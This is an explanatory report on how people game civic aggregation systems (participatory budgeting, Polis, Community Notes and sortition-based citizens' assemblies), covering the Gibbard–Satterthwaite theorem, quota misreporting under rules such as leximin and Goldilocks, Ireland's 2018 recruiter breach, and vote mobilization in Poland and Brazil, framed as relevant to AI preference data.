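# Strategic behavior and manipulation in deployed civic aggregation systems, and what it predicts for AI preference data

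## Four civic systems and the ways people can game them

Governments and online platforms sometimes ask the public a question and then have to combine thousands of answers into one result. A city counts votes on which playgrounds to repair, or a ministry collects opinions on a draft law and looks for points that most people accept. These procedures are aggregation systems, and anyone who cares about the result has a reason to learn how the procedure works and try to manipulate it. Theorists have studied such manipulation since at least the 1960s. Participatory budgeting, Polis, Community Notes and citizens' assemblies show it in practice, because people have used all four to settle things they cared about.

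AI developers aggregate judgments too. They show people two or more outputs from a model and record which one each person judged better. These records are called preference data, and the paid raters or volunteer users who provide them are the rater pool. Developers use the data to rank models or to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to train another model. Distorted judgments in the rater pool can therefore affect how a model behaves for millions of other people.

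### What goes in and what comes out

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects a fixed sum of money will pay for. A resident who manipulates the result can get public money for a project that would otherwise have missed the cut. Porto Alegre in Brazil began the practice in 1988. In New York, residents draft proposals at neighborhood assemblies and refine them with city agencies (New York City Council, April 2026). More than 128,000 people across 22 districts voted there this year (New York City Council, May 2026). In one district, about 6,200 voters chose five of 13 proposals, including new school bathrooms and a police station's air conditioning, at a total cost of $1.85 million, according to East Side Feed's *Upper East Siders Just Decided How Nearly $2 Million in Public Funding*. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) describes three types of ballot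 used on a Stanford platform that has hosted more than 150 of these votes. Voters either approve up to K projects, rank up to K, or fill a "knapsack" with any projects whose total cost fits the budget. With approval and knapsack ballots, the organizer lists the projects by votes received and funds them from the top down, but must still choose what to do when a project no longer fits the remaining money. If the budget is $100 and the projects cost $70, $50 and $30 in order of popularity, an organizer who skips whatever doesn't fit will fund the first and third.

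Polis is an online tool for finding out where a crowd agrees. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software then sorts participants into opinion groups with similar votes, using k-means, a clustering method that places each person in the group whose average voting pattern is nearest. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, the grouping is meant to let participants see where they stand relative to others and to bring out points of rough consensus. The organizer receives a map of the groups, the statements typical of each, and the statements that found support across them. Someone who distorts the votes could mislead the public body that reads the map, making a pet proposal look like common ground or a faction look larger than it is.

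Community Notes lets contributors on X, formerly Twitter, write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues describe the scoring as a search for notes on which people who disagreed in their past ratings now agree. Such a rule is called a bridging algorithm. It infers who disagrees with whom from rating histories alone, without labels for left and right. If contributors from different sides do not agree on a note, the note does not appear. Baxter gives security as one reason for not simply adding up the votes, since X publishes both the ratings and the code, and anyone planning an attack can read them. A successful attacker could put a correction under an opponent's post or keep one from appearing under an ally's.

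A citizens' assembly is a panel of residents that organizers draw by lot from volunteers to deliberate on a public question. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. Organizers send letters to a random sample of the population, and those willing to serve, typically 2 to 5% of the people contacted, join a pool. Because volunteers differ from the rest of the population, organizers set quotas with a minimum and maximum number of seats for each trait they care about, such as gender, age or place of residence. They then run a selection procedure that fills the panel within those quotas. The advice of this small group can change national law. Ireland's assembly, for example, led to the legalization of abortion there in 2018. A participant who cheats could gain a seat and a say in that advice.

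### Five kinds of gaming

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences to get a better result. Suppose a resident likes the new library best but is sure it will win without her vote. She leaves it off her approval ballot and gives the slot to a bike lane that is close to the cutoff, instead of a project she likes more that has no chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the familiar example of the 2000 American presidential election, when many people whose first choice was Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore.

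Mobilization means getting real, eligible supporters to take part. For example, a parents' association emails every family at a school, and the families vote for the school's bathrooms. Companies can do this too, as Airbnb did when it emailed its members in Taiwan about a Polis conversation on home-sharing.

In coordinated rating, often called brigading, several users agree to rate the same items the same way to change the items' status. The pilot version of Community Notes, which opened in January 2021 with 500 contributors, had no bridging algorithm yet and accepted any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful. A note with 30 favorable ratings out of 40 would have 75% and fail. If 23 friends then agreed to rate it helpful, it would have 53 out of 63, just over 84%, and pass.

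Fake accounts, or sybils, are multiple accounts that one person or group controls and presents as different people. The friends in the example above could be one man with 23 logins. How hard it is to create fake accounts depends on what the organizer checks. Gelauff and Goel report that organizers on the Stanford platform can ask for confirmation by text message, personal information or a code issued in advance, or can allow free-form entry with no verification. Organizers can also void ballots afterwards if a voter turns out to be ineligible. With a text-message check, an extra vote costs roughly as much as an extra phone number. Extra accounts have more effect on a bridging algorithm if they first build up a history of disagreeing with each other, because the synthetic consensus they later create then looks like agreement across a divide.

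When a selection lottery uses quotas, volunteers can improve their odds by misreporting their traits. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 40 seats, 10 of which must go to people without a university degree, and only 50 of the volunteers have no degree. If the organizers draw at random within each category, a volunteer without a degree has a one in five chance of a seat and a graduate about one in 32. A graduate who falsely claims to have no degree improves her odds about sixfold. More refined selection procedures can make the problem worse. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes a case in which a volunteer who guesses the right traits to claim can raise the chance of selection to 1.

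### Why mobilization is disputed

Unlike the other tactics on the list, mobilization doesn't require anyone to lie. Parties and unions routinely turn out their supporters, and organizers of civic votes usually want more of this. In Boston's latest round of participatory budgeting, the city recruited voters through community organizations.

Trouble begins with the reading of the result. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Winning Proposals of the 2026 Participatory Budgeting Initiative* describes eight winning proposals that "reflect priorities identified and selected by Boston residents". The city collected 4,841 votes. Boston had about 675,000 residents at the 2020 census, so even if every vote came from a different person, fewer than 1% of them voted. As an account of what the voters wanted, the result stands however they came to vote. As an account of what Boston wants, it depends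 on the voters resembling everyone else, and a successful campaign by one group is a good way to make sure they don't. (Low turnout may have seen to that already. Nothing in the city's account suggests an organized bloc.)

Campaigns are also more worthwhile when a few votes can decide the result. In the Polish city of Elbląg, 10,752 people took part in this year's vote, and each could back one of 29 citywide projects. According to portel.pl's *Znamy wyniki głosowania w XV edycji Budżetu Obywatelskiego*, a local news report, a school sports complex costing 1.5 million złoty won with 974 votes, about 9% of those who voted. Neutering the city's free-roaming cats came second with 972, so three more votes would have put it first. The mayor funded both projects. The article mentions no campaign on either side, but a small one could have changed the result, and three more honest votes would not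 have been fraud. Whether they would have distorted the result depends on whether the vote was a contest among those who voted or an estimate of what Elbląg's residents prefer.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves

People who cite the famous impossibility result on strategic voting often overstate what it proves. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved it independently. It covers rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and pick a single winner without using chance. Any such rule is manipulable if at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator.

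A dictator is a voter whose favorite among the possible winners always wins, however the others vote. A rule is manipulable if, for at least one set of true rankings, some voter can get a winner she truly prefers by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ballot stays the same. Otherwise, the rule is strategyproof.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has five voters rank four candidates under the Borda count, which here gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. With honest ballots, C wins with 10 points, ahead of A with 9, D with 6 and B with 5. One voter, whose true order is A, C, B, D, submits A, B, D, C instead. C loses two points and drops to 8, B and D gain one each, and A, her favorite, still has 9 and wins.

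But she had to know that C led A by a single point and that neither B nor D was close enough to win with the extra points she gave them. The theorem guarantees only that some such situation exists. Gibbard (1977) states explicitly in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that "manipulable" refers to a logically possible situation. The proof doesn't establish how often such situations arise, whether voters notice them, or whether they act on them.

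With only two options, the theorem does not apply and majority vote is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by voting for the option she likes less. This result does not carry over to Polis and Community Notes, even though their users face simple choices such as agree or disagree. A vote in these systems also helps determine which group the voter belongs to, or whom she appears to disagree with, and so affects how her other votes count. The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options. If everyone instead has an ideal point on a single scale, such as the size of a budget, and likes options less the further they are from it, choosing the median of the reported ideals is strategyproof and makes nobody a dictator.

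Participatory budgeting doesn't fit the ranked version neatly, because it selects a set of projects, often from approval ballots. But changing the ballot does not rule out strategic behavior in general. Gibbard proved a broader result in 1973, which covers any nontrivial procedure where people's actions determine the outcome without chance. In any such procedure, at least one person can have preferences for which no action is best regardless of what the others do.

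Adding chance does help, but it has drawbacks. If one ballot is drawn at random and its first choice is adopted, nobody has a reason to lie. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with ranked ballots that allow no ties, every strategyproof rule using chance is a lottery over two kinds of rule: those in which only one voter can affect the outcome, and those that confine the outcome to a fixed pair of options. He called his own examples unattractive. Citizens' assemblies also use lotteries, but their inputs are volunteers' traits rather than rankings of options, so they need separate theorems. Both of Gibbard's results concern one voter misreporting one set of preferences in a fixed electorate, so they don't cover other kinds of gaming, such as the parents' emails and the man with 23 logins.

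### Four grades of evidence

Theorems are one kind of evidence about gaming. They are certain, given their assumptions, and can cover attacks nobody has tried. For example, *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proves that a particular lottery for citizens' assemblies limits the gains from misreported traits as well as possible, under assumptions adapted from earlier work. Such a proof can't establish how many volunteers actually lie about themselves.

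Simulations test a system with invented participants. The Community Notes team simulated some attacks during the pilot, though Baxter says they relied mostly on real contributors' data. Researchers can use simulations to study situations that have not come up yet, but they have to decide how the simulated attackers behave, and real attackers may be lazier or more inventive.

An attack tested offline on real data comes closer to practice. A researcher copies the ballots or ratings that people submitted, adds or alters some, and reruns the count without touching the live system. This is feasible for Community Notes because X publishes its ratings and code. If the verdict changes, the attack would have worked on that data, provided nobody at the company noticed and responded.

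Behavior observed in real use is the only grade of evidence that can establish that people do these things. But it consists largely of cases that somebody caught or boasted about, and the most successful gaming may go undetected. Observers can also see gaming where there is none. Gelauff and Goel compared pairs of ballots from the same voters on the same projects, one official and one for research only. In most elections, people chose significantly more expensive projects when approving up to K of them than when filling a knapsack. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake this effect of the ballot format for a campaign for the expensive projects.

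## Misreported traits and recruiter shortcuts in citizens' assemblies

Organizers of citizens' assemblies and similar panels most often invite a random sample of people and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, puts the share that recruit in these two stages at 59%. Each volunteer fills in a form giving traits such as age, gender, education and place of residence, and sometimes an opinion on the topic. A computer program then draws a panel that meets quotas based on these answers.

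The last step is hard to rig if organizers carry it out in public. They can have the program generate 1,000 valid panels, publish an anonymized list of them, and pick one by drawing a three-digit number with lottery balls. Volunteers can count the panels that include them, so someone on 50 of the 1,000 knows that she has a 5% chance of being selected. But the program doesn't check the answers on the forms, so a volunteer who lied about her education is listed with the education she claimed. Selection can also go wrong earlier, if recruiters don't pick people at random. Researchers have studied false answers mainly with theorems and offline tests, whereas the best-documented recruiter shortcut happened in a real assembly in Ireland.

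### Why a quota rewards a false answer

In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, Flanigan, Liang and colleagues give an example whose numbers are based on a real pool. An organizer wants 10 people to discuss climate policy. In the population, 80% are more concerned about climate change and 20% are less concerned, so she reserves eight seats for the first group and two for the second. She invites 1,000 households, and 100 people volunteer. Because people who worry about the climate are much keener to come, 96 of the volunteers are from the first group and only four are from the second.

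A concerned volunteer who answers truthfully is one of 96 people competing for eight seats, so her chance of selection is about 8%. If she claims to be less concerned, she is one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40%. She doesn't need inside information to see that lying helps, because anyone can guess that people who care less about the climate are less likely to volunteer for a panel on it. The organizer can't check whether she reported her opinion truthfully.

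Volunteers may lie for different reasons, so Flanigan and colleagues measure manipulation in three ways. Internal manipulability is the most that a liar, or a group of liars working together, can raise the selection chance of one of its own members. In the example it is almost 32 percentage points. External manipulability is the most they can change somebody else's chance. In the example, each of the four people who really are less concerned drops from a 50% chance of a seat to 40%. Composition manipulability is the number of seats that liars can take from another group on average. Here, the false claimant gets a seat meant for a less concerned person 40% of the time, so that group loses 0.4 of a seat on average. All three measures assume that lying has no downside for the liars and that they know both the selection rule and the whole pool. Real volunteers will usually know less, although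 they can look up population figures in the census and study who came forward for past assemblies.

One liar does limited damage, but other volunteers can reason as she did. Lying improves a volunteer's chance of selection until 16 of the 96 more concerned volunteers have done it. The forms then show 20 less concerned people and 80 more concerned ones, the same proportions as in the population, and every volunteer has a 10% chance of selection. The panel meets its quotas, but people who are truly less concerned fill only 0.4 of its 10 seats on average, the same as if the organizer had drawn 10 volunteers at random without quotas.

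Changing the lottery can't remove the incentive to lie while the quotas stand. With two seats for four people and eight seats for 96, the average chances are 50% and about 8%, however the organizer draws the names. The gap closes only if the volunteers already resemble the population, in which case the organizer hardly needs quotas. Flanigan and colleagues also prove a more general result for the class of rules they study, that there are arbitrarily large pools in which a lie raises someone's chance by at least a fixed fraction of the average chance. Since the average chance is seats divided by volunteers, recruiting more people can shrink the gain but not eliminate it.

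### How the choice of lottery changes the gain

When quotas cover a single trait, the organizer has little choice about the odds of selection. But real assemblies often have quotas for four to seven traits, which many different lotteries can satisfy.

Many organizers use a rule called leximin, which is meant to be fair to volunteers by keeping anyone's chance of a seat from being close to zero. It first finds the lotteries that make the lowest chance in the pool as high as possible. Among those, it raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, then the third-lowest, and so on. However, the rule doesn't penalize very high chances, and volunteers who lie about their traits can exploit this.

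The proof by Flanigan and colleagues uses a pool in which one combination of traits is missing. In a version with invented numbers, a panel of 20 must be half city people and half country people, and also half graduates and half non-graduates. The 901 volunteers include 200 city graduates, 200 country non-graduates and 501 city non-graduates, but no country graduates. To meet both quotas, the panel would need a country graduate for every city non-graduate. The 501 city non-graduates therefore have no chance of being selected, while the other 400 volunteers have a 5% chance each.

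One of the 501 now claims to be a country graduate. A valid panel includes either her and exactly one of the remaining 500 city non-graduates, or none of these 501 people, so the chances of those 500 add up to hers. The most a lottery can give all of them is 1 in 500 each, which requires putting her on every panel. Leximin raises the lowest chances first, so it puts her on every panel, and her chance goes from 0 to 1. Nash welfare, which maximizes the product of everyone's chances, has the same weakness. In similar pools, a group of liars up to almost half the size of the panel can all guarantee themselves seats.

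The opposite rule, minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible. In the invented pool, it gives the false claimant a chance of just under 5%, about the same as the city graduates. But it does this by almost never using her to balance other volunteers, which leaves the 500 honest city non-graduates with about 1 chance in 10,000 each. Flanigan and colleagues show that rules of this kind limit manipulation well in general. They study a family of rules that penalize a lottery for departing from equal chances, with a setting p that determines how heavily large departures count. They prove a ceiling on a liar's gain that shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1−1/p), where n is the number of volunteers. At p = 2, four times as many volunteers halve the ceiling. As p grows without limit, the rule becomes essentially minimax and the same increase cuts the ceiling to a quarter, which is the fastest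 reduction possible for any rule in their class.

Two newer rules are meant as compromises. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* proposes Goldilocks, which picks a lottery that minimizes the sum of two ratios: the highest chance of selection divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. In the invented pool, the average chance is about 2.2%. Goldilocks gives the claimant about 22 times that and each of the 500 honest people about 1/22 of it. *Maximally Random Sortition* proposes MaxEntropy, which picks every valid panel with equal probability. This is equivalent to drawing 20 names at random and redrawing all 20 until they meet the quotas, though the program uses a much faster method.

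The table shows the results of the four rules in the invented pool and in a pool with 10 times as many volunteers of each kind but still only one liar.

| Selection rule | False claimant's chance | Chance of each honest city non-graduate | False claimant's chance, pool 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 1 in 500 | 100% |
| Goldilocks | 50% | about 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| MaxEntropy | 58% | about 1 in 865 | 11% |
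| Minimax | 5% | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

Recruiting more people helps under every rule except leximin. At the original pool size, a volunteer who tells this lie still gains a lot under both compromise rules, even though both have proofs of resistance to manipulation. MaxEntropy's proof covers how fast the gain shrinks as the pool grows, so it guarantees little for a pool of 901. The Goldilocks proof assumes that when everyone answers truthfully, every volunteer fits on at least one valid panel, which isn't true of the 501 city non-graduates.

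Where that assumption holds and no combination of traits in the pool is too rare, Goldilocks is clearly better than leximin at limiting what people can gain by lying together. If c of the n volunteers lie together, the most that one of them can gain is roughly proportional to √c/n under Goldilocks, but can be proportional to c/n under leximin. If an organizer expects 1% of volunteers to lie however many she recruits, a larger pool gives no protection under leximin, because c grows as fast as n. Under Goldilocks, quadrupling the number of volunteers would still halve the most that one liar could gain.

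### Tests on real pools

Flanigan and colleagues also tested false answers on data from eight real recruitments. Five pools came from the Sortition Foundation in Britain and one each from the Center for Blue Democracy, Healthy Democracy and New Democracy. The pools ranged from 161 volunteers for 44 seats to 1,727 for 110, with quotas on four to seven traits. In each test, a single volunteer changed her answers, the program recalculated everyone's chances, and the researchers recorded the largest gain anyone could make. To simulate better recruitment, they copied each pool until it had at least 100 volunteers per seat, compared with about four to 16 in the originals.

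The study tested three ways a volunteer could lie about her traits. In the first, she misreports at most one trait, choosing the lie that most raises her chance of selection, which takes detailed knowledge of the pool. In the second, she claims the most underrepresented value of every trait, which takes only a rough idea of who tends not to volunteer. In the third, she copies the combination of traits with the highest chance of selection when everyone in the pool reports honestly.

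In the two pools that the researchers present as typical, leximin and Nash welfare stayed highly manipulable by the first two methods no matter how many times the researchers copied the pool, even when the liar misreported only one trait. The gains from lying fell quickly under the rules that penalize high chances of selection. The third method lost its value as pools grew, because the group the liar joined grew too. The most damaging lies instead claimed a combination of traits that nobody in the pool had, like the country graduate in the invented example. The simplest strategy, claiming the most underrepresented value of every trait, would have harmed nearly everyone who tried it in two of the eight pools under three of the rules.

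Copying a pool only roughly simulates recruiting more people, because it multiplies the existing combinations of traits without adding missing ones. A real campaign that brought in 10 times as many volunteers would probably find a few rural graduates, and anyone falsely claiming to be one would then have to compete with them for selection. The tests may therefore overstate how manipulable leximin would remain in a large real pool.

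The researchers also measured how unrepresentative each pool was. For every value of every trait, they divided its share of the population by its share of the pool. The pool's score was the largest of these ratios minus the smallest. In the climate example, less concerned people make up 20% of the population and 4% of the pool, a ratio of 5, and the score is about 4.2. The real pools scored between 3.18 and 15.28. Under the minimax-like rule, people could gain more by lying, relative to the average chance of selection, in pools with higher scores. The largest pool had the highest score, so a large pool is not necessarily representative.

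An organizer can therefore reduce the temptation to misreport by making recruitment more even or by dropping the quotas on the most skewed traits. Dropping quotas quickly reduced manipulability in the pool that Flanigan and colleagues show in detail, except under leximin, which remained manipulable until very little bias was left. But dropping quotas is an odd defense, because in the climate example it would mean giving up the two seats for less concerned people, and the average panel would then look the same as when 16 volunteers lie.

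Changing the selection rule also has drawbacks. In each of the eight pools, the rules that resisted manipulation best in these tests gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* reports better results for Goldilocks in nine real pools. In seven of them, the lowest and highest selection chances it gave volunteers were both within 10% of the best achievable. In the pool where its highest chance was furthest above the achievable minimum, it was 1.38 times that minimum, while leximin's was 3.5 times.

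In four of the nine pools, though, the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat under any selection rule. This is common. *Maximally Random Sortition* compares leximin, Goldilocks, MaxEntropy and an older method on 47 real pools, and under all four the median pool had at least one volunteer who was almost certain to be selected. A second volunteer who claimed the same traits could also expect a good chance of selection. In such pools a better lottery can do little to lower the highest chances, so the organizer has to loosen the quotas or recruit more people with the rare traits.

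### Do volunteers lie?

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* reports anecdotes from people who run these lotteries that some volunteers misreport their traits. These volunteers usually seem to want a seat for themselves or to take seats from another group. They tend to claim membership of more marginalized groups, which are usually also short of volunteers, and they favor identities that are hard to verify or challenge. They appear to act alone.

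This resembles the second method in the tests, which takes little knowledge. It also suggests that practitioners haven't yet met the danger that the theorems about large coalitions describe. The incentive to lie is proven, and practitioners report that people act on it, but their anecdotes don't include numbers. An organizer can't learn from them whether one volunteer in 1,000 lies or one in 20, and the anecdotes probably leave out the liars whom nobody suspected.

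Organizers can verify some traits, such as age and address, by asking for proof. Education and occupation take more effort to check, and no document can prove an opinion. Keeping the quotas secret wouldn't help much, because organizers usually base them on public census figures. Organizers who want a panel balanced by opinion therefore have to weigh the value of that balance against how easily people can fake their answers. If they set quotas only on traits they can check, the panel in the climate example could be balanced by age and address but still consist almost entirely of people who are worried about the climate.

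### The Irish recruiter

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose work led to the legalization of abortion, was much less vulnerable to volunteers misreporting their traits to improve their odds of selection, because it didn't accept applications. Instead, it hired a polling company, RED C, to recruit 99 members and 99 substitutes door to door. RED C picked districts across the country to match the population. In each district, an interviewer started at a random address, called at every nth house, and chose randomly among the people available there. The interviewer also had to meet quotas for gender, age and social class, and was not allowed to recruit friends or family members together.

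This procedure still depended on what people said about themselves. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, recruiters asked everyone whether they had campaigned, or intended to campaign, for an interest group on any of the Assembly's topics, and anyone who said yes was excluded. RED C's staff asked again in a follow-up interview, where they also rechecked social class. A campaigner who wanted a seat would have had to lie twice and risk exposure, since the Assembly published its members' names and general areas.

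In February 2018 the Citizens' Assembly announced that seven of its newest members had not been recruited through the door-to-door procedure. Members had been dropping out, mostly because of illness, family or work, and the Assembly replaced 53 over its lifetime. In December and early January, RED C recruited 13 replacements for the meeting of January 13 and 14. One recruiter found seven of the 13 by telephone. According to RED C's audit, quoted in Newstalk's *It has emerged that seven replacement members were recently chosen*, the recruiter had asked friends and family whether they knew people "who fit the criteria" and had then completed the survey with those people over the phone.

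The seven apparently had the right traits, so a check of the quotas would have found nothing wrong, but they weren't selected at random. People suggested by one recruiter's friends and relatives may well have more in common than randomly chosen people of the same age and class, and quotas on a few traits can't correct for that. None of the published accounts gives a motive or suggests that the recruiter cared how the Assembly voted. Saving effort is a plausible motive, since phoning is easier than knocking on random doors in the weeks around Christmas to find someone of a particular age, sex and class.

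The seven attended only that one weekend, but they voted on how Ireland should hold referendums. The Assembly later decided that it could no longer determine the majority view on four of its questions. On one, 52% had favored the single transferable vote, a form of proportional representation in which voters rank the options, for referendums with more than two options. On another, 51% had favored spreading voting over several days. At most 99 people voted, so these were leads of about four votes and two votes, and seven doubtful ballots could have reversed either result. The other two questions concerned early voting and limiting the number of referendums held at the same time. The chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy, said the Assembly would give parliament full details in its report. She was satisfied that the breach had not affected earlier topics, which included abortion.

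A random check by the Assembly's secretariat uncovered the breach, but only after the seven had voted. The secretariat then removed them. RED C suspended the recruiter and apologized, according to The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited*. The company also audited its earlier recruitment for the Assembly and concluded that this was an isolated incident. The Assembly published the audit in full, but RED C had reviewed its own work. The Pro Life Campaign, which opposed the Assembly's best-known recommendation, soon called for a full audit of recruitment, as the Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process* reports. The presence of seven improperly recruited members at a meeting on voting procedure had given the campaign a reason to question how the Assembly recruited everyone else.

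There had been a similar complaint in Ireland before. *Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Abortion as a Model for Democratic Change* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2018) describes concern about the country's earlier Constitutional Convention, whose members included a married couple and next-door neighbors. Random selection from a whole country would very rarely produce this pattern, but it is weaker evidence than an established breach.

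The organizers of a later assembly, for Dublin, replaced door-to-door interviewers with invitations posted to 14,000 randomly selected households, each of which could nominate one adult to apply. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* for Dublin gives the aims as a better geographic spread and a more inclusive, higher-quality random selection, and doesn't mention the events of 2018. The change keeps interviewers from filling places with people they can reach easily, but it lets each household decide who applies. If the organizers then balance the panel by quota, applicants again have a reason to answer falsely.

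## Mobilizing voters in participatory budgeting

Any eligible resident can vote in participatory budgeting, without a lottery or quotas, but most don't, so a project's backers gain more by getting their own supporters to vote than by winning over opponents. Fronda.pl's *Gdańszczanie aodwracają się od Budżetu Obywatelskiego?* cites city figures showing that 34,475 people voted in Gdańsk's latest round, a turnout of 8.2%, down from 10.03% the year before. Eska's *Mamy wstępne wyniki Konińskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego* reports that just over 3,000 people cast valid votes in the smaller city of Konin, which had almost 4.5 million złoty to allocate. That is nearly 1,500 złoty per voter.

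Many cities also divide the money among neighborhoods. A new playground then competes only with other projects in its neighborhood, for the votes of people who live nearby. With so few voters, a school or football club that can bring out a few hundred people may well decide the result.

### How many votes it takes

Most margins are wider than this year's two-vote margin in Elbląg, but the number of extra voters needed can still be small. Elbląg's vote for its 2025 budget is a useful example because portel.pl's *Terapia logopedyczna wygrała Budżet Obywatelski* lists both votes and costs. The city had 1.1 million złoty for citywide projects, and 6,864 people voted. Officials skipped any project that cost more than the remaining money.

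| Citywide project | Place | Votes | Cost (złoty) | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech therapy | 1 | 941 | 330,000 | Yes |
| Workshops, conferences and concerts | 2 | 845 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Sidewalk and cycle path on Królewiecka Street | 3 | 578 | 1,100,000 | No |
| Music festival | 4 | 558 | 320,000 | Yes |
| Purchase of a ship from 1892 | 5 | 418 | 307,000 | Yes |
| Murals | 12 | 146 | 10,000 | Yes |
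| Rest area in a school orchard | 13 | 101 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Pool sessions for parents of disabled children | 14 | 98 | 10,000 | Yes |

The sidewalk came third and got nothing, because the first two projects had left only 670,000 złoty. It could win only by coming first, which required 942 votes, 364 more than it had. Those additional supporters, equal to about 5% of the number who voted, would have directed the whole pool to one street and left nothing for the seven projects that won.

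Cheap projects need far less support to get funded. In one of Elbląg's districts, the city funded an 85,000-złoty playground renovation that came 18th, second to last. It received 46 votes, a number that the parents of two school classes could cast. More popular projects missed out because they cost more than the remaining budget.

### Neutral reminders in Brazil

Getting more people to vote changes the result only if the extra voters want something different from those who would have voted anyway. Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon (2017), in *A Get-Out-the-Vote Experiment on the World’s Largest Participatory Budgeting Vote in Brazil*, tested whether they do. The vote, held in June 2014 in the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, covered 192 million reais of the state's budget for the following year.

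Peixoto and colleagues randomly divided 43,384 people into four groups of about equal size. All of them had voted online in the previous two years and had left both an email address and a phone number. One group received nothing. The other three each received three emails and a text message from the governor's digital office between May 30 and June 4. The first of these three got only basic information about the vote. The second also read that this was a chance to make the government work on their priorities, and the third also read that voting online could earn them two extra tickets in a raffle for 1 million reais. All voters were already eligible for the raffle, so this message only told people about it.

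Turnout was 22.6% in the group that received no messages and 4.7 percentage points higher in the other three groups combined. The plain information message raised turnout the most, by 5.5 points, and the raffle message the least, by 3.9. These are large effects for emails and texts. Peixoto and colleagues attribute them to the repeated contact and the link straight to the voting site.

They could also compare how the groups voted, which is rarely possible in ordinary elections because ballots are secret. Before decrypting the votes, the state's computing agency labeled each one with the voter's experimental group and removed everything that identified the voter.

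Voters could pick up to four public works from a list of as many as 20, most with a price attached, and up to two of five policy areas as priorities for their region. Those who received no reminder chose projects that cost, on average, 65.1% of the highest total they could have chosen. The figure was 0.2 points lower for the reminded groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of voters choosing each policy area, including health, infrastructure and security, differed by less than one point between those who were reminded and those who weren't.

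Peixoto and colleagues conclude that neutral campaigns can raise participation "without skewing the outcome", which is somewhat stronger than their data allow. Turnout in the reminded groups was 27.3%, but 22.6% would have voted anyway, so the messages brought in only about one voter in six. If these extra voters had been 19 points more likely to choose health than the other voters, the share choosing health in the reminded groups would have moved by only about three points. The study had roughly an 81% chance of detecting a 19-point gap between the two kinds of voters. Its estimates of the gaps in policy preferences range from 1.8 to 4.8 points, and each is compatible with no gap and with a gap of more than 10 points. The experiment makes a very large difference unlikely but doesn't rule out one that could matter in a close vote.

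It also compared policy areas and prices rather than individual projects, so the extra voters could have been just as keen on health as everyone else and still have preferred a different clinic. The reminders went only to people who had voted before, reaching 27.4% of those who voted in 2012 and 2013, and people who had never voted may well want different things.

A football club that writes only to its own members is targeting one side's supporters. Peixoto and colleagues say they would expect such a campaign to shift the result because more of those supporters would vote, but they didn't test one. Their turnout figure allows a rough estimate. If messages raise turnout by 4.7 points among people who all back the same project, the project gains 47 votes for every 1,000 people contacted. At that rate, the backers of the second-placed project in Elbląg would have had to contact about 64 additional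 supporters to overturn this year's two-vote margin. The sidewalk's backers would have had to contact about 7,700. A message from a coach or a head teacher might work better than one from a governor's office, or worse if the recipients have never voted before.

### Campaigns for particular projects

The most disputed recent campaign was in Kraków, where a series of projects called "Piłkarskie marzenia", or Football Dreams, won almost 10 million złoty in last year's vote, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Budżet obywatelski nie powinien być tylko corocznym konkursem popularności*. Critics complained about the wholesale collection of votes and doubted that the training and equipment would be open to everyone. Aleksandra Piotrowska, an activist with a local group, told Radio Kraków that unauthorized people were collecting votes and taking ballots to polling points in bulk, with rewards for whoever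 collected the most. The deputy mayor, Łukasz Sęk, said he would be careful about calling it a scam. He said that residents had cast the votes, officials had counted them, and there was no evidence that people had brought in filled-in ballots on a mass scale, but that the city would still check the ballots.

Rewards for bringing in voters are not suspicious in themselves. TVP Info reported that Warsaw residents could enter a contest with prizes for the eight people who encouraged the most others to vote. The concern in Kraków is who filled in the ballots. A club member who fills in a neighbor's ballot may be inventing his preference, and in the count that ballot looks the same as one that records the neighbor's real preference because he completed it himself and the member only delivered it.

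An earlier Kraków project came closer to that line. The proposal to buy three gliders and offer training and sightseeing flights was among the winners of the city's 2016 budget. Radio Kraków's *Pieniądze za głosy?* describes an online job advertisement that promised canvassers, not voters, 1,000 złoty for 215 votes, or a little under five złoty a vote. A vice-president of the local flying club denied paying for votes, saying that the club had paid only for promotion and that he hadn't seen the advertisement.

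The station then found a man who had signed a list of supporters at an air show. When he later tried to register on the voting site, an account with his details already existed under a misspelled surname. Someone had opened it two days after he signed, and he concluded that they had voted in his name. Nobody had shown who was responsible, but a canvasser paid per vote has an obvious reason to cast votes in the names of people who signed.

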